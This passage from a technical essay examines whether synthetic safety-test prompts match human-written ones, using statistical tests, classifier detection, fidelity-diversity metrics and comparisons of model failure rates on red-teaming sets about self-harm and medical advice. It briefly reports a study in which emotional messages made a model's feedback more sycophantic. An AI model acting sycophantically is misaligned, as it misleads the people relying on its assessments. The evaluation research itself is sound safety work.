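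For a cosine, the developer counts the shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one or lower.

Koplenig (2019), in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, gives a small example. Three segments of one author's speech contain 70, 74 and 72 different words, and three segments of another's contain 67, 69 and 71, so the averages differ by 3. There are 20 ways to divide the six segments into two groups of three. In two of them, the first group's average is at least 3 higher than the second's, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

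The developer should shuffle whole prompts, because the words in a prompt are not independent. Kilgarriff randomly divided texts from the British National Corpus into two groups and compared each word's frequency using a chi-squared test, which assumes that words are independent. The test found significant differences for many words, including most of the common ones, even though the groups differed only by chance.

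Shuffling whole texts avoids this because it accounts for words that cluster in a few of them. In another of Koplenig's examples, a word appears twice in each of one author's five segments and once in each of the other's, and the p-value is 0.005. If the first author used the word once in four segments and six times in the fifth, the averages would be the same, but the p-value would be 0.515. A single prompt that repeats "overdose" six times is similarly poor evidence that two sets differ.

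After each shuffle, the developer has to recalculate anything that depends on the set labels, including TF-IDF weights based on the two pooled sets. If the developer fitted one topic model to both sets together, each prompt's topic shares can stay the same because the fit didn't use the labels. A model fitted only to the reference set has to be refitted after each shuffle. The developer should also remove near-duplicates before shuffling, since shuffling them separately would treat copies as independent evidence.

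The same method works for a single word or topic. *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) applies it to differences in word frequency. Testing 20 topics at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average, so a common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, or 0.25% per topic here.

### The bootstrap interval

A p-value doesn't say how large the difference is. A bootstrap interval gives a range of plausible sizes by treating the prompts in each set as a stand-in for the source they came from:

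1. Draw prompts at random from the reference set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the synthetic set.
3. Calculate the divergence between the two resampled sets.
4. Repeat many times, such as 10,000, and find the values L and U that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results.
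5. Report the interval from 2D − U to 2D − L, where D is the original divergence, and replace negative limits with 0.

The interval from L to U, which many people report, doesn't work for small divergences. Suppose two sets of 100 prompts come from the same source and the model has 20 topics. The true divergence is 0, but noise makes D average 0.069 bits. Resampling adds about the same amount of noise again, so the resampled divergences average about 0.14 bits, and an interval from L to U would be centred there. The interval in step 5 subtracts the extra noise and is centred near 0.

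Resampling cannot add a kind of prompt that the reference set lacks. With 50 human-written prompts, the interval reflects the variation among those 50 and does not account for rare harms that none of them cover.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

A developer who gets a p-value of 0.16 from a permutation test can correctly report that the sets do not differ significantly, but not that they are similar. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) explains that a test can fail to find a difference because it lacks the power to detect one. In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulations, the JS test detected a real shift only 27% of the time with 200 items per sample.

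Very large sets have the opposite problem. Kilgarriff (2005) argues in *Language is never, ever, ever, random* that the hypothesis of no difference is never true of language, and that enough data will almost always disprove it. The hypothesis is already false when comparing human-written and synthetic prompts, since people wrote one set and a model wrote the other, and classifiers can often tell human from machine text.

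If a non-significant result counted as success, the developer would therefore do best by testing as few prompts as possible.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of similarity. The developer first chooses a margin θ, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least θ, and rejecting it requires strong evidence that the difference is smaller. Too little data therefore leads to no conclusion instead of a finding of similarity.

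For a signed difference, such as the gap between two topic shares, the usual method is two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above θ and one to rule out a difference below −θ. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −θ and θ. The table shows the results for the share of self-harm prompts, using a margin of five percentage points and standard formulas for two proportions.

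| Prompts per set | Reference share | Synthetic share | p-value for a difference | 90% interval (points) | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 10% | 0.16 | −21.6 to 1.6 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 20% | 19% | 0.57 | −3.9 to 1.9 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 20% | 18.5% | 0.007 | −2.4 to −0.6 | Yes |

The equivalence test gives a more useful answer than the ordinary test in the first and last rows. In the first row, the synthetic set has half as many self-harm prompts as the reference set, yet the ordinary test finds no significant difference. In the last row, the ordinary test finds a highly significant difference that is too small to matter by the developer's standard.

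A divergence can't be negative, so it needs only one test. The developer can calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit, which is 2D minus the 5th percentile of the bootstrap results, and conclude that the sets are equivalent if the limit is below θ. Liu and Gandy develop more formal tests for whole distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which can be applied to embeddings. Their versions based on a normal approximation can produce false findings of equivalence too often when the margin or the sample is small. Their bootstrap versions control this error better but are less likely to detect real equivalence.

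### How to justify a margin

The developer has to set the margin before seeing the result, because someone who has already seen a divergence of 0.03 bits can always find a reason to allow 0.04. Liu and Gandy suggest using the smallest difference at which the test would reach a chosen power. That margin reflects what the data can show, but this is a weak justification for a safety test, because a smaller reference set would get a more lenient margin.

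The second human-written set offers a better starting point. If prompts written by two groups of people about the same harms typically differ by 0.03 bits after correcting for noise, it is reasonable to allow a synthetic set the same difference. However, two carelessly written human sets could justify a very wide margin.

Mixing texts in known proportions can give a margin a concrete meaning. In *Using Word Frequency Lists*, Kilgarriff mixed text from the Guardian and the British Medical Journal in steps from all one to all the other, then checked whether similarity measures put the mixtures in the right order. He explains in *Measures for corpus similarity and homogeneity* that human judgements of similarity are too coarse to check the measures against. A safety developer could replace 5%, 10% and 20% of a reference sample with prompts about different harms and record the score each time.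 The margin could then be the distance between the reference set and a sample with 10% of its prompts replaced.

The most defensible margin is derived from the failure rate, since that is what the test reports. Suppose the target model fails on 20% of self-harm prompts, 2% of fraud prompts, and somewhere between the two on every other topic. If a fraction d of the prompts would have to change topic for the two sets to have the same mix of topics, the difference in topics can change the overall failure rate by at most 18d percentage points. A developer who can accept a change of one point therefore needs d to be at most 1/18, or about 5.6%.

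A standard inequality guarantees that d is at most √(2 × JS), with JS in nats, so a JS divergence below 0.0015 nats (0.0022 bits) keeps d within this limit. That threshold is less than a third of the noise floor for two sets of 1,000 prompts and 20 topics. By the chi-squared approximation, even two sets from the same source would need roughly 3,000 prompts each to have a 50% chance of falling below it. The guarantee covers the worst case, so testing the shares of the highest-risk topics directly would usually take fewer prompts. The guarantee also assumes that the model fails equally often on human-written and synthetic prompts about the same topic, which a topic comparison cannot check.

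An overall margin of 0.02 bits, for example, would let a category with a 1% share disappear. The developer should therefore also set separate margins for the most severe categories, and for some of them might reasonably require a minimum number of prompts instead of a similar share.

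## What can differ between sets that match on words and topics?

Two prompt sets can score perfectly on both TF-IDF similarity and topic-model agreement and still differ in ways that matter for safety. In "Should I tell my doctor, not my sister, about the pills?", the writer is considering telling a doctor. Swapping "doctor" and "sister" keeps the same words, but now the writer is considering keeping it from the doctor. The second message is riskier, and a safe response should encourage the writer to tell the doctor too.

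The two questions contain the same words the same number of times, so their TF-IDF vectors are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. LDA also ignores word order, so the expected topic proportions are the same. (Random sampling might give slightly different proportions, but it could do that for two copies of one prompt.) If a generator made a swap like this in every prompt of a reference set, the pooled cosine similarity would be 1 and the expected topic proportions would be equal. Changing the stop-word list, the number of topics or the prior wouldn't distinguish the two sets, because their word counts would still match.

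Counting pairs of neighbouring words helps only a little. With scikit-learn's default tokeniser, seven of the nine word pairs in the first question also occur in the second, and the cosine on raw counts is 19/21 = 0.90.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Human raters judged whether the sentences in each pair meant the same thing. The best models trained on earlier datasets were right less than 40% of the time. Adding PAWS examples to their training raised this to 85%, but models that couldn't use context from the wider sentence still failed.

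Switching to embeddings may not solve the problem. *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, a 2021 study of neural similarity measures, found that all the measures it examined relied on word overlap. The researchers compared a sentence with a paraphrase that shared few of its words and with a non-paraphrase that shared many. Newer embedding models may do better, and a developer can check by scoring a few pairs like the doctor and sister questions.

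### Intent, speaker, context and indirect requests

Word counts leave out intent as well as word order. The two questions about car trackers discussed earlier, for example, have the same subject but opposite intents. *TRIDENT*, a 2025 method for generating red-teaming prompts, treats variety of vocabulary and variety of malicious intent as separate dimensions, since a set can have plenty of one and little of the other.

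The sets can also differ in who is speaking. "How long can someone safely go without eating?" means something different coming from a nurse than from a fourteen-year-old who has stopped eating. Sometimes a single word identifies the speaker. If a message has 30 different, equally weighted words, and "nurse" is changed to "patient", the cosine similarity between the two versions is 29/30, or about 0.97.

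Some of the context may be missing from the prompt. "Is that too many?" is harmless after a question about biscuits but alarming after one about sleeping tablets. If both sets store only the last message of each conversation, they can match perfectly on words and topics even when the conversations differ.

People also say dangerous things indirectly. "I've found a home for my dog and written all my letters" could be a sign of suicidal intent, but a topic model would probably assign it to a topic about pets. Generators may not produce many messages like this, and some developers exclude them. For one category of red-teaming prompts, Deniz and colleagues tell their generator to use direct phrasing, without role-play or hypothetical framing, and to keep prompts to three sentences, reasoning that real users type concise requests. These restrictions are reasonable for testing whether a model refuses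 direct requests, but the resulting set can't show how it handles indirect ones.

In a conversation with several turns, the order of the messages can change the risk. Suppose a user asks which medicines are dangerous together and then says that their partner has left. The model answers the medicine question before the user mentions the breakup. If the user mentions the breakup first, the model has a reason to be careful when it answers. A developer who pools each conversation into one document will get the same word counts either way.

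### Measured differences between human and machine messages

Most of the measurements come from research on user simulators, language models that play the user's side of a conversation. The messages they write aren't safety prompts, but a model that writes safety prompts does much the same task.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same AI agent. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's; 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%; and 14.6% expressed uncertainty, compared with 7.3%. Simulators tended to give all their details at the start, whereas people were more likely to give some and wait to be asked for the rest.

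Fixing one difference can make others worse. When the researchers used these findings to write more realistic instructions for GPT-5-mini, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the model's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The experiment used only 50 tasks, so better instructions might still work.

Sets with similar average lengths can still differ in style. *Lost in Simulation*, another 2026 comparison of simulated and human users, found similar numbers of turns and words per turn in the two groups' conversations. But simulated users included politeness markers such as "please" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for human users, and questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. The similar lengths don't necessarily conflict with Zhou and colleagues' results, because two sets can have the same average length even if one contains hardly any very short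 messages.

Simulated users also make too few mistakes. *TRACER* (2026) recorded why judges identified simulated users as non-human. With Gemini and Doubao models, judges cited a lack of imperfections such as typing errors, fillers and unfinished sentences in 93.8% to 98.8% of cases.

These differences remain when the content is held roughly constant. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared 998 real chat messages with a language model's reconstructions of them. A judge model rated how much each version sounded like a user, and the real messages averaged 4.07 out of 5, compared with 2.94 for the reconstructions. The largest gap was in the pacing of information.

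Emotional tone also differs. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an automatic grader scored users from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning how readily they agreed with and praised the assistant. Real users averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41. A synthetic safety set with the same bias would have too few users who argue, insult the model or reject its advice.

Variety is harder to measure. A common method is to divide the number of different word sequences in a set by the total number of word sequences. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) does this for image-safety prompts. A set with 80 word pairs, 60 of them different, scores 0.75. Adding an exact copy of every prompt halves the score to 0.375, even though the set still contains all the original prompts, so sets being compared should be the same size.

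A popular way to increase variety is to ask for prompts that a particular persona might write. But in *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025), persona-based prompts scored worse than two human-written collections on every diversity measure. Reading a sample might not reveal the lower diversity. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out that a simulator that keeps producing similar messages can be a poor model of a population even if each message looks reasonable on its own.

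### A computational Turing test

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, measured how easily software could tell human from machine text. They had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, working from a description of the user to imitate. They then trained a classifier based on the language model BERT on equal numbers of human and machine replies. It was right at least 85% of the time on held-out replies for every model and platform, compared with 50% for guessing.

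The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to detect. Describing the user made little difference, but ten examples of the user's earlier replies helped, as did relevant posts from the user's history. With the best set-ups, detection accuracy fell to between 75% and 85% for most of the base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. The researchers also generated 20 candidates for each reply and kept the one that a second classifier was most likely to mistake for human. This typically lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points, but never to 50%.

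To find out what distinguished the generated replies from human ones, the researchers trained another classifier on interpretable features, such as word count and punctuation. An automatic toxicity score was among the most useful features for nearly every model. Hashtags and emojis were important on X, while word count and average word length mattered more on Bluesky and Reddit. With improved prompts, average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms. A separate vocabulary comparison showed differences in categories such as positive emotion, affection and optimism.

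Eight of the nine models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so newer and larger models might write more convincingly. However, the ninth, with 70 billion, was not clearly more human-like than the others.

Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, show how much measured similarity depends on the features compared. They gave Qwen3 8B three of a user's earlier replies on X, along with the posts those replies answered, and asked it to reply to a fourth post. For each group of features, they averaged the values separately over all the human and all the machine replies, then took the cosine between the two averages.

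| Features | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, emotion and sentiment | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Parts of speech and named entities | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Clusters of embeddings | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Style, complexity and tone | 0.79 | 0.84 |

A developer who reported only the first row could make a strong claim of similarity. Even in that row, the machine replies covered a wider range of topics and expressed positive emotions more often than the human ones. Without a human-to-human baseline, it's hard to judge how low 0.79 is. Fine-tuning the model on 5,000 examples raised the embedding scores to 0.97 and 0.96 but left the style scores at 0.80 and 0.90.

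Münker and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate human replies, prompted replies and replies from the fine-tuned model. Using only TF-IDF weights, a classifier identified the prompted replies with an F1 score of 0.83 in German and 0.78 in English. (F1 combines how many of them it found with how often it was right, and 1 is perfect.)

TF-IDF weights can reveal differences that a single cosine similarity can miss. Suppose "crucial" appears once in a third of the synthetic prompts and in none of the human ones. If prompts average ten words, the word makes up only about 3% of the synthetic text, so the pooled cosine may barely change. But a classifier that labels every prompt containing "crucial" as synthetic, and every other prompt as human, would be right 67% of the time on sets of equal size.

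### The classifier two-sample test

A developer can turn this kind of detection into a statistical test:

1. Take equal numbers of human-written and synthetic prompts.
2. Set some of each aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to tell which set a prompt came from.
4. Count how many of the held-out prompts it gets right, and compare this with guessing.

If the two sets came from the same source, the classifier would have a 50% chance of getting each answer right. With 200 held-out prompts, it would need 113 right answers (56.5%) for a p-value below 0.05. With 20, which may be all that a 50-prompt reference set allows, it would need 15 (75%).

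The accuracy also gives a minimum size for the difference. If a classifier's true accuracy is a, at least a fraction 2a − 1 of the prompts in one source would have to change for that source to match the other. At 85% accuracy, that is at least 70% of the prompts. A better classifier might raise this minimum.

A classifier trained to tell the sets apart has an advantage over a cosine or a topic divergence because the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which words or topics to compare. The classifier learns which features separate the sets, and the most useful ones show the developer where to look for differences.

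This is also the test's main weakness, because the classifier can use any difference between the sets, whether or not it matters. If every synthetic prompt still has a label such as "Scenario:", the classifier can reach 100% accuracy from that label alone. Prompts made from the same idea can also inflate accuracy if they appear in both the training and test sets, since a classifier trained on one paraphrase can easily recognise another.

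A result near 50% may just mean that there was too little data, as with a permutation test, or that the classifier cannot detect the relevant difference. A classifier that uses only word counts could do no better than chance on the doctor and sister prompts.

### Matching averages and missing extremes

A synthetic set can match the average of a reference set while leaving out its most extreme members. If 10% of human-written prompts have a severity of 1, 80% a severity of 3 and 10% a severity of 5, the average is 3. A synthetic set in which every prompt has a severity of 3 has the same average but none of the most severe cases.

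Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Open Synthetic University Assignment Rubric and Submission Dataset for LLM Educational Feedback*, found a clear example outside safety work. They made synthetic versions of 10,000 computer science submissions from an Australian university. For each one, a model read a real submission, assessed its errors and wrote a new submission of the same quality for a similar assignment. The model then marked its own work and revised it until the two marks were close.

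The researchers compared a sample of real and synthetic submissions using two standard sets of language measures. The cosine similarity was 0.976 across 83 features of style and psychological vocabulary, and 0.944 across 68 measures of readability and sentence structure.

Three language models graded both the real and synthetic submissions. Real submissions with marks below 40 out of 100 averaged 18.17, while their synthetic counterparts averaged 48.06. Qian and colleagues explain that the generator tended to write coherent, working answers and had difficulty reproducing severe misunderstandings. They warn against using the dataset to identify struggling students.

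Some of this gap could be regression to the mean. When graders are inconsistent, the submissions with the lowest marks include some that were marked too low by chance, and their synthetic counterparts would tend to score higher even if the imitation were perfect. But the same effect should have lowered the marks of the best submissions' counterparts. For real marks of 80 or more, the synthetic marks were on average only 0.30 higher, so the generator seems to have been inaccurate mainly when imitating bad work.

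Safety developers should also worry that a model trained to write clearly may tidy up messages that are hard to follow, such as those someone might write while drunk, panicking or having a psychotic episode. These messages could be a small part of the reference set and still be among the most important to test.

### Measuring fidelity and diversity

A synthetic set can fail by containing prompts unlike anything people write, or by leaving out prompts that people do write. Precision and recall measure these failures separately. Precision is the share of synthetic prompts that fall within the region the human prompts occupy, and recall is the share of human prompts that fall within the region the synthetic prompts occupy. Researchers often describe precision as measuring fidelity and recall as measuring diversity or coverage.

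The regions used to compute precision and recall usually come from embeddings. In one common version, the developer draws a sphere around each human prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the human set. Together, these spheres make up the human region, and the synthetic region is built the same way from the synthetic prompts. Suppose human prompts fall into ten equally common and well-separated groups, and all the synthetic prompts belong to one of them. Precision is then 100%, because every synthetic prompt falls in the human region, and recall is 10%, because only a tenth of the human prompts fall in the synthetic region. A single similarity score would not show this difference.

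This version has several weaknesses. An isolated prompt gets a very large sphere, which can cover regions with no real examples. The measure also doesn't count how many synthetic prompts fall in a region, so a few can cover a group that makes up half of the reference set. And if the embedding model places two prompts with opposite intents close together, precision and recall won't distinguish them.

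*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated conversations on matching subjects. The researchers extracted the user's goal from each of 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, then gave the goals to 24 simulators. A language model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers embedded the descriptions, sorted them into 500 clusters and compared what share of the real and simulated sets fell into each cluster.

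They computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions. With real users first, a high score means the simulator misses common human behaviours (low recall). With simulated users first, a high score means the simulator behaves in ways that real users rarely do (low precision). They also reported the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the simulator closest to real users, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence from them of 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. The divergence between real users with similar goals was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The noise formula from the previous section, (K − 1)/(4n), gives 499/20,000 = 0.025 nats for these sample sizes, so the human baseline is about what chance alone would produce. A simple classifier also distinguished real from simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator.

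When the researchers applied the same method to the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, the divergences were low for every simulator. They attribute this to overlap in words and meaning, which hid the differences in behaviour. This result is probably the most direct evidence that text similarity can mislead a developer whose synthetic prompts cover the right subjects. It depends on a language model's descriptions of behaviour, although people shown three descriptions picked out the one from a different cluster 86.7% of the time.

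Mehri and colleagues then used TF-IDF on the descriptions to find what Gemini 3.1 Pro missed in the coding conversations. Real users were more often terse and commanding, while the simulated ones were too friendly and grateful. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the coding divergence from 0.246 to 0.226, so using several generators may help a little.

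MAUVE, the cluster-based score mentioned earlier, uses mixtures of the two sets in every proportion, not just the equal mixture that the Jensen-Shannon divergence uses. Each mixture gives one score for synthetic text that is unlike human text and another for human text that the synthetic set misses. MAUVE is the area under the curve these scores form, from near 0 for very different sets to 1 for identical ones. It reflects both kinds of failure, but a developer can't tell from the final number alone which one caused a low score. The score also depends on the number of clusters, the embedding model, and the sample size.

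Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, split a single distance into two parts to avoid this. They represent each set as a list of points in embedding space with weights, such as the centres of its clusters. N is the average distance from a synthetic point to the nearest human one. W is the average distance the synthetic points would have to move to match the human set, including the share at each point. C is the average distance between two random draws from the human set. Then

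fidelity = exp(−N / C)

diversity = exp(−(W − N) / C)

Suppose half the human prompts are about medicines and half are about self-harm, and the two topics are a distance of 1 apart. Two random human prompts are on different topics half the time, so C is 0.5. If every synthetic prompt is about medicines and is at that topic's point, N is 0 and fidelity is 1. Half the synthetic prompts would have to move a distance of 1 to match the human set, so W is 0.5 and diversity is exp(−1), or about 0.37.

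Wang and colleagues tested the measures on synthetic maths problems. Their datasets had similar fidelity but different diversity, and models trained on the more diverse ones did better on a separate test. This supports distinguishing fidelity from diversity in training data, though a safety set has a different purpose.

A synthetic set can still omit rare harms. If the human set had 100 equally common topics, all at a distance of 1 from each other, leaving one out would lower diversity only to 0.99. Severe categories therefore still need to be checked one by one, which requires consistent labels. Bavalatti and colleagues found that different datasets used labels such as "NSFW" and "sexual content" interchangeably, so they relabelled all the prompts with one taxonomy before comparing coverage. A safety developer whose reference and synthetic sets use different labels should do the same.

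### When a difference doesn't matter

A safety test can use synthetic prompts that are recognisably machine-written. If every synthetic prompt ends with a full stop and no human prompt does, a classifier can separate them perfectly. But if the target model responds the same way with or without the full stop, this difference doesn't affect the failure rate.

A difference in style biases the failure rate only if it changes how often the target model responds unsafely. Suppose polite wording lowers a model's chance of failing by two percentage points. If 39.2% of synthetic messages and 19.9% of human messages are polite, as in *Lost in Simulation*, the synthetic failure rate would be about 0.4 points too low. Many developers could accept that error. If the effect were the same for every target model, it wouldn't change their ranking.

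In Pagan and colleagues' experiments, the set-ups that made machine-written replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to what the real users had written. On Reddit, the median cosine similarity with the real reply fell from 0.25 to 0.20. A developer who kept only the prompts that a classifier labelled as human-written might get more natural wording but lose content the test needs.

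Some differences are deliberate. A developer may want 100 prompts about suicide methods even if they make up only 1% of real messages, because a 1,000-prompt set with that proportion would include only ten, too few to measure a failure rate. Adding more makes the synthetic set less like the reference set but the test more useful, as long as the developer reports results by category or reweights them to match real proportions.

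Some evidence also suggests that imperfect synthetic data can produce similar results. Qian and colleagues had ten language models write feedback on real and synthetic submissions, then compared the two sets of feedback on seven features, such as encouragement. The two sets agreed 84.7% of the time on average. However, three of the features were almost always present or almost always absent, so agreement on them was nearly automatic. For the other four, the average was about 74%. Language models also wrote the synthetic submissions and assessed the feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may share biases.

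Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for fast, repeatable comparisons, with people completing a smaller set of tasks to check the main conclusions. This approach seems sensible for synthetic safety prompts too. Differences in typing errors and politeness may be harmless, and a developer can test this by changing them and rerunning the target model. Differences in intent, speaker or severity are more serious because they change which response would be safe.

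## Do similar-looking prompt sets give the same result on a model?

A developer can test directly whether a synthetic set can replace a reference set by running both on the same target models. Researchers have done this a few times, mostly outside safety work, with very mixed results. Some synthetic tests rank models in exactly the same order as human-written ones, but in one comparison the best model on the human-written test was the worst on the synthetic one. There seems to be no published study of whether sets with closer TF-IDF or LDA agreement also give closer safety results, so developers have to rely on indirect evidence.

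### Self-harm and medical prompts

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made the most relevant comparison. The NodeSyn method generates safety prompts in three steps. A fine-tuned model divides a subject into three levels of increasingly specific topics. Another model searches for published sources on those topics and lists the occupations, demographic groups and countries they mention. A generator then writes prompts that combine a topic with a group and a country.

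The researchers, who work at Google, put these prompts to four language models that they call A to D. They also used human-written prompts from published datasets and "generic" synthetic prompts, which a model wrote from much simpler instructions. An automatic rater marked the responses, with these failure rates:

| Subject | Model | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
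| Self-harm | A | 15.9% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Self-harm | B | 8.9% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| Self-harm | C | 1.9% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
| Self-harm | D | 4.8% | 2.0% | 14.6% |
| Medical advice | A | 20.3% | 9.0% | 26.7% |
| Medical advice | B | 31.8% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| Medical advice | C | 17.5% | 6.9% | 31.3% |
| Medical advice | D | 24.9% | 5.1% | 28.8% |

The paper's main claim is that NodeSyn produced failure rates up to five times those of human-written prompts. Only one of the eight results shows a fivefold increase, Model C on self-harm, partly because Model C rarely failed on the human-written prompts. Model D's rate only tripled, but it rose by more percentage points (9.9, compared with 8.0 for Model C). On medical advice, Model B failed at almost the same rate on both sets of prompts.

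The table also shows that synthetic prompts vary widely. Model B failed on 5.1% of one synthetic medical set and 32.3% of the other. In both subjects, the average failure rate on human-written prompts was between the averages for the two synthetic sets. Even leaving out NodeSyn's third level of topics lowered the average failure rate on its prompts from 29.8% to 24.9% for medical advice and from 16.5% to 13.8% for self-harm.

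These sets shared their subjects. Human reviewers considered all the medical prompts relevant to medical advice, and only 2% of the self-harm prompts they checked were off the subject. So prompts about the same broad subject can produce very different failure rates. Rashid and colleagues didn't compare the sets' vocabularies or fit a topic model, so we can't tell from their results whether a finer comparison would have predicted the differences.

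On self-harm, the human-written and NodeSyn prompts ranked the models in the same order, A, B, D, C, from most failures to fewest (Kendall's τ = 1). On medical advice, the two rankings agreed less (τ = 0.33), and Model C had the fewest failures on the human-written prompts but the second most on NodeSyn's. The generic medical prompts nearly reversed the human-written order, with the two models that had the most failures on the human-written prompts tying for the fewest. Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so two rankings would match perfectly by chance about 4% of the time.

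### What a higher failure rate can mean

Rashid and colleagues conclude that NodeSyn is better at finding failures. The higher failure rate could also come from harder prompts, a change in what the test measures, or a fault in the scoring.

Some evidence suggests that NodeSyn's prompts are less explicit. The researchers gave the self-harm prompts to guard models, separate classifiers that screen text for danger. One classified 56.4% of NodeSyn's prompts as safe, compared with 13.7% of the human-written ones. A target model that relies on obvious warning signs would do worse on less explicit prompts. Whether they are a better test depends on how often real users write that way, which only real conversations could show.

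The human-written self-harm prompts may also be unusual. Rashid and colleagues give their source as a 2021 paper on detecting suicidal ideation in social media forums. If many of the prompts are forum posts, their writers were talking to other people and had no reason to ask a chatbot for anything.

What the test measures may also have changed. On medical advice, a response counted as a failure if it answered the question without a disclaimer, such as saying that the model isn't a doctor. A response that included a disclaimer did not count as a failure, even if it went on to recommend specific drug doses. Most of the failures on the medical prompts came from questions about malpractice liability and emergency protocols. A chatbot that explains malpractice liability without saying it isn't a doctor breaks the rule but seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

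The self-harm results have a similar problem. For Model B, two of the biggest sources of failures were prompts about injury severity, written for researchers, and prompts about social isolation, written for healthcare professionals. To be marked safe, a response had to include specific and immediate help resources. That rule makes sense for someone in distress, but a nurse asking about isolated patients could get a good answer without a crisis number.

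The scoring could also be at fault. Human reviewers checked 700 of the automatic ratings and found 60 errors (8.6%). If the rater had wrongly marked 8.6% of safe responses as unsafe everywhere, Model C's rate on human-written self-harm prompts could not have been as low as 1.9%. So the errors must be unevenly spread, or many of them must be unsafe responses that the rater marked as safe. The researchers give only one error rate for all the sets together.

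Rater errors alone could produce a large difference if they are more common on one prompt set than the other. Suppose a target model fails on 3% of prompts in both sets and the rater catches every failure. If the rater also wrongly flags 1% of the safe responses in one set and 7% in the other, the measured failure rates will be 4.0% and 9.8%.

Using another judge changed the comparison. By the automatic rater, the average failure rate on self-harm was 7.9% for human-written prompts, 5.1% for generic ones and 16.5% for NodeSyn's. One guard model, judging the same kind of prompt and response pairs, flagged 2.1%, 4.2% and 4.2%, respectively. The generic prompts therefore had a lower failure rate than the human-written ones under the first judge but a higher rate under the second. Rashid and colleagues interpret the guard models' low rates as a sign that these models miss subtle problems. That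 may be right, but the automatic rater could also be too strict.

Equal failure rates would leave some of the same doubts about whether one prompt set can replace another. Model B's failure rates on the two medical sets are nearly equal, but the ranking of the four models on the same prompts suggests that the NodeSyn set is not a good substitute. A developer who saw only Model B's rates might conclude that it is.

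Research on search engines shows how a model judge and a synthetic test set can share a bias. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* reports experiments in which GPT-4 gave search systems higher scores than human judges did and favoured systems and queries that resembled its own output. Synthetic tests often overestimated search systems based on language models, especially when a model also judged which results were relevant. A safety developer who uses one model both to write prompts and to mark responses could have the same problem.

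### Emotional prompts from people and from a model

Patel and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o mini, to write the 415 synthetic emotional messages, to answer test questions with either these or the 17 human-written messages attached, and to judge the answers. A typical message for anger was "This is a bit annoying, but I can probably manage it on my own".

The messages barely affected accuracy on factual questions. The largest change came with human-written encouragement, where accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. With machine-written encouragement, it rose from 89% to 89.5%. Baseline accuracy, measured without an emotional message, ranged from 89% to 93% across the conditions. This four-point range is twice the largest change, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that either kind of message improves accuracy.

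The differences in sycophancy were larger. The researchers had the model write feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems with and without an emotional message, then asked it which version was more positive. A score of 0.5 means the message made no difference, and a higher score means it made the feedback more positive. These are the averages over the three kinds of work:

| Emotion | Human-written messages | Machine-written messages |
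|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Joy | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Insecurity | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Encouragement | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Machine-written messages scored higher for every emotion except insecurity, although human-written messages scored higher on maths for anger and joy. The conclusion about encouragement depends on the set, because the human-written messages made the feedback slightly less positive while the machine-written ones made it clearly more positive.

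This is weak evidence of a general difference between human and machine prompts. There were only about four human-written messages per emotion, so one odd message could change an average a lot, and the researchers ran no significance tests. More positive feedback also isn't always sycophantic, since an accurate assessment can have a kinder tone. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model throughout could have made the results circular.

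Machine-written anger lowered the average toxicity score by 1.89% and human-written anger lowered it by 0.14%, a 14-fold difference. Both reductions were small on the scale from 0 to 1 (0.0055 and 0.0004), so this ratio also needs the original figures beside it.

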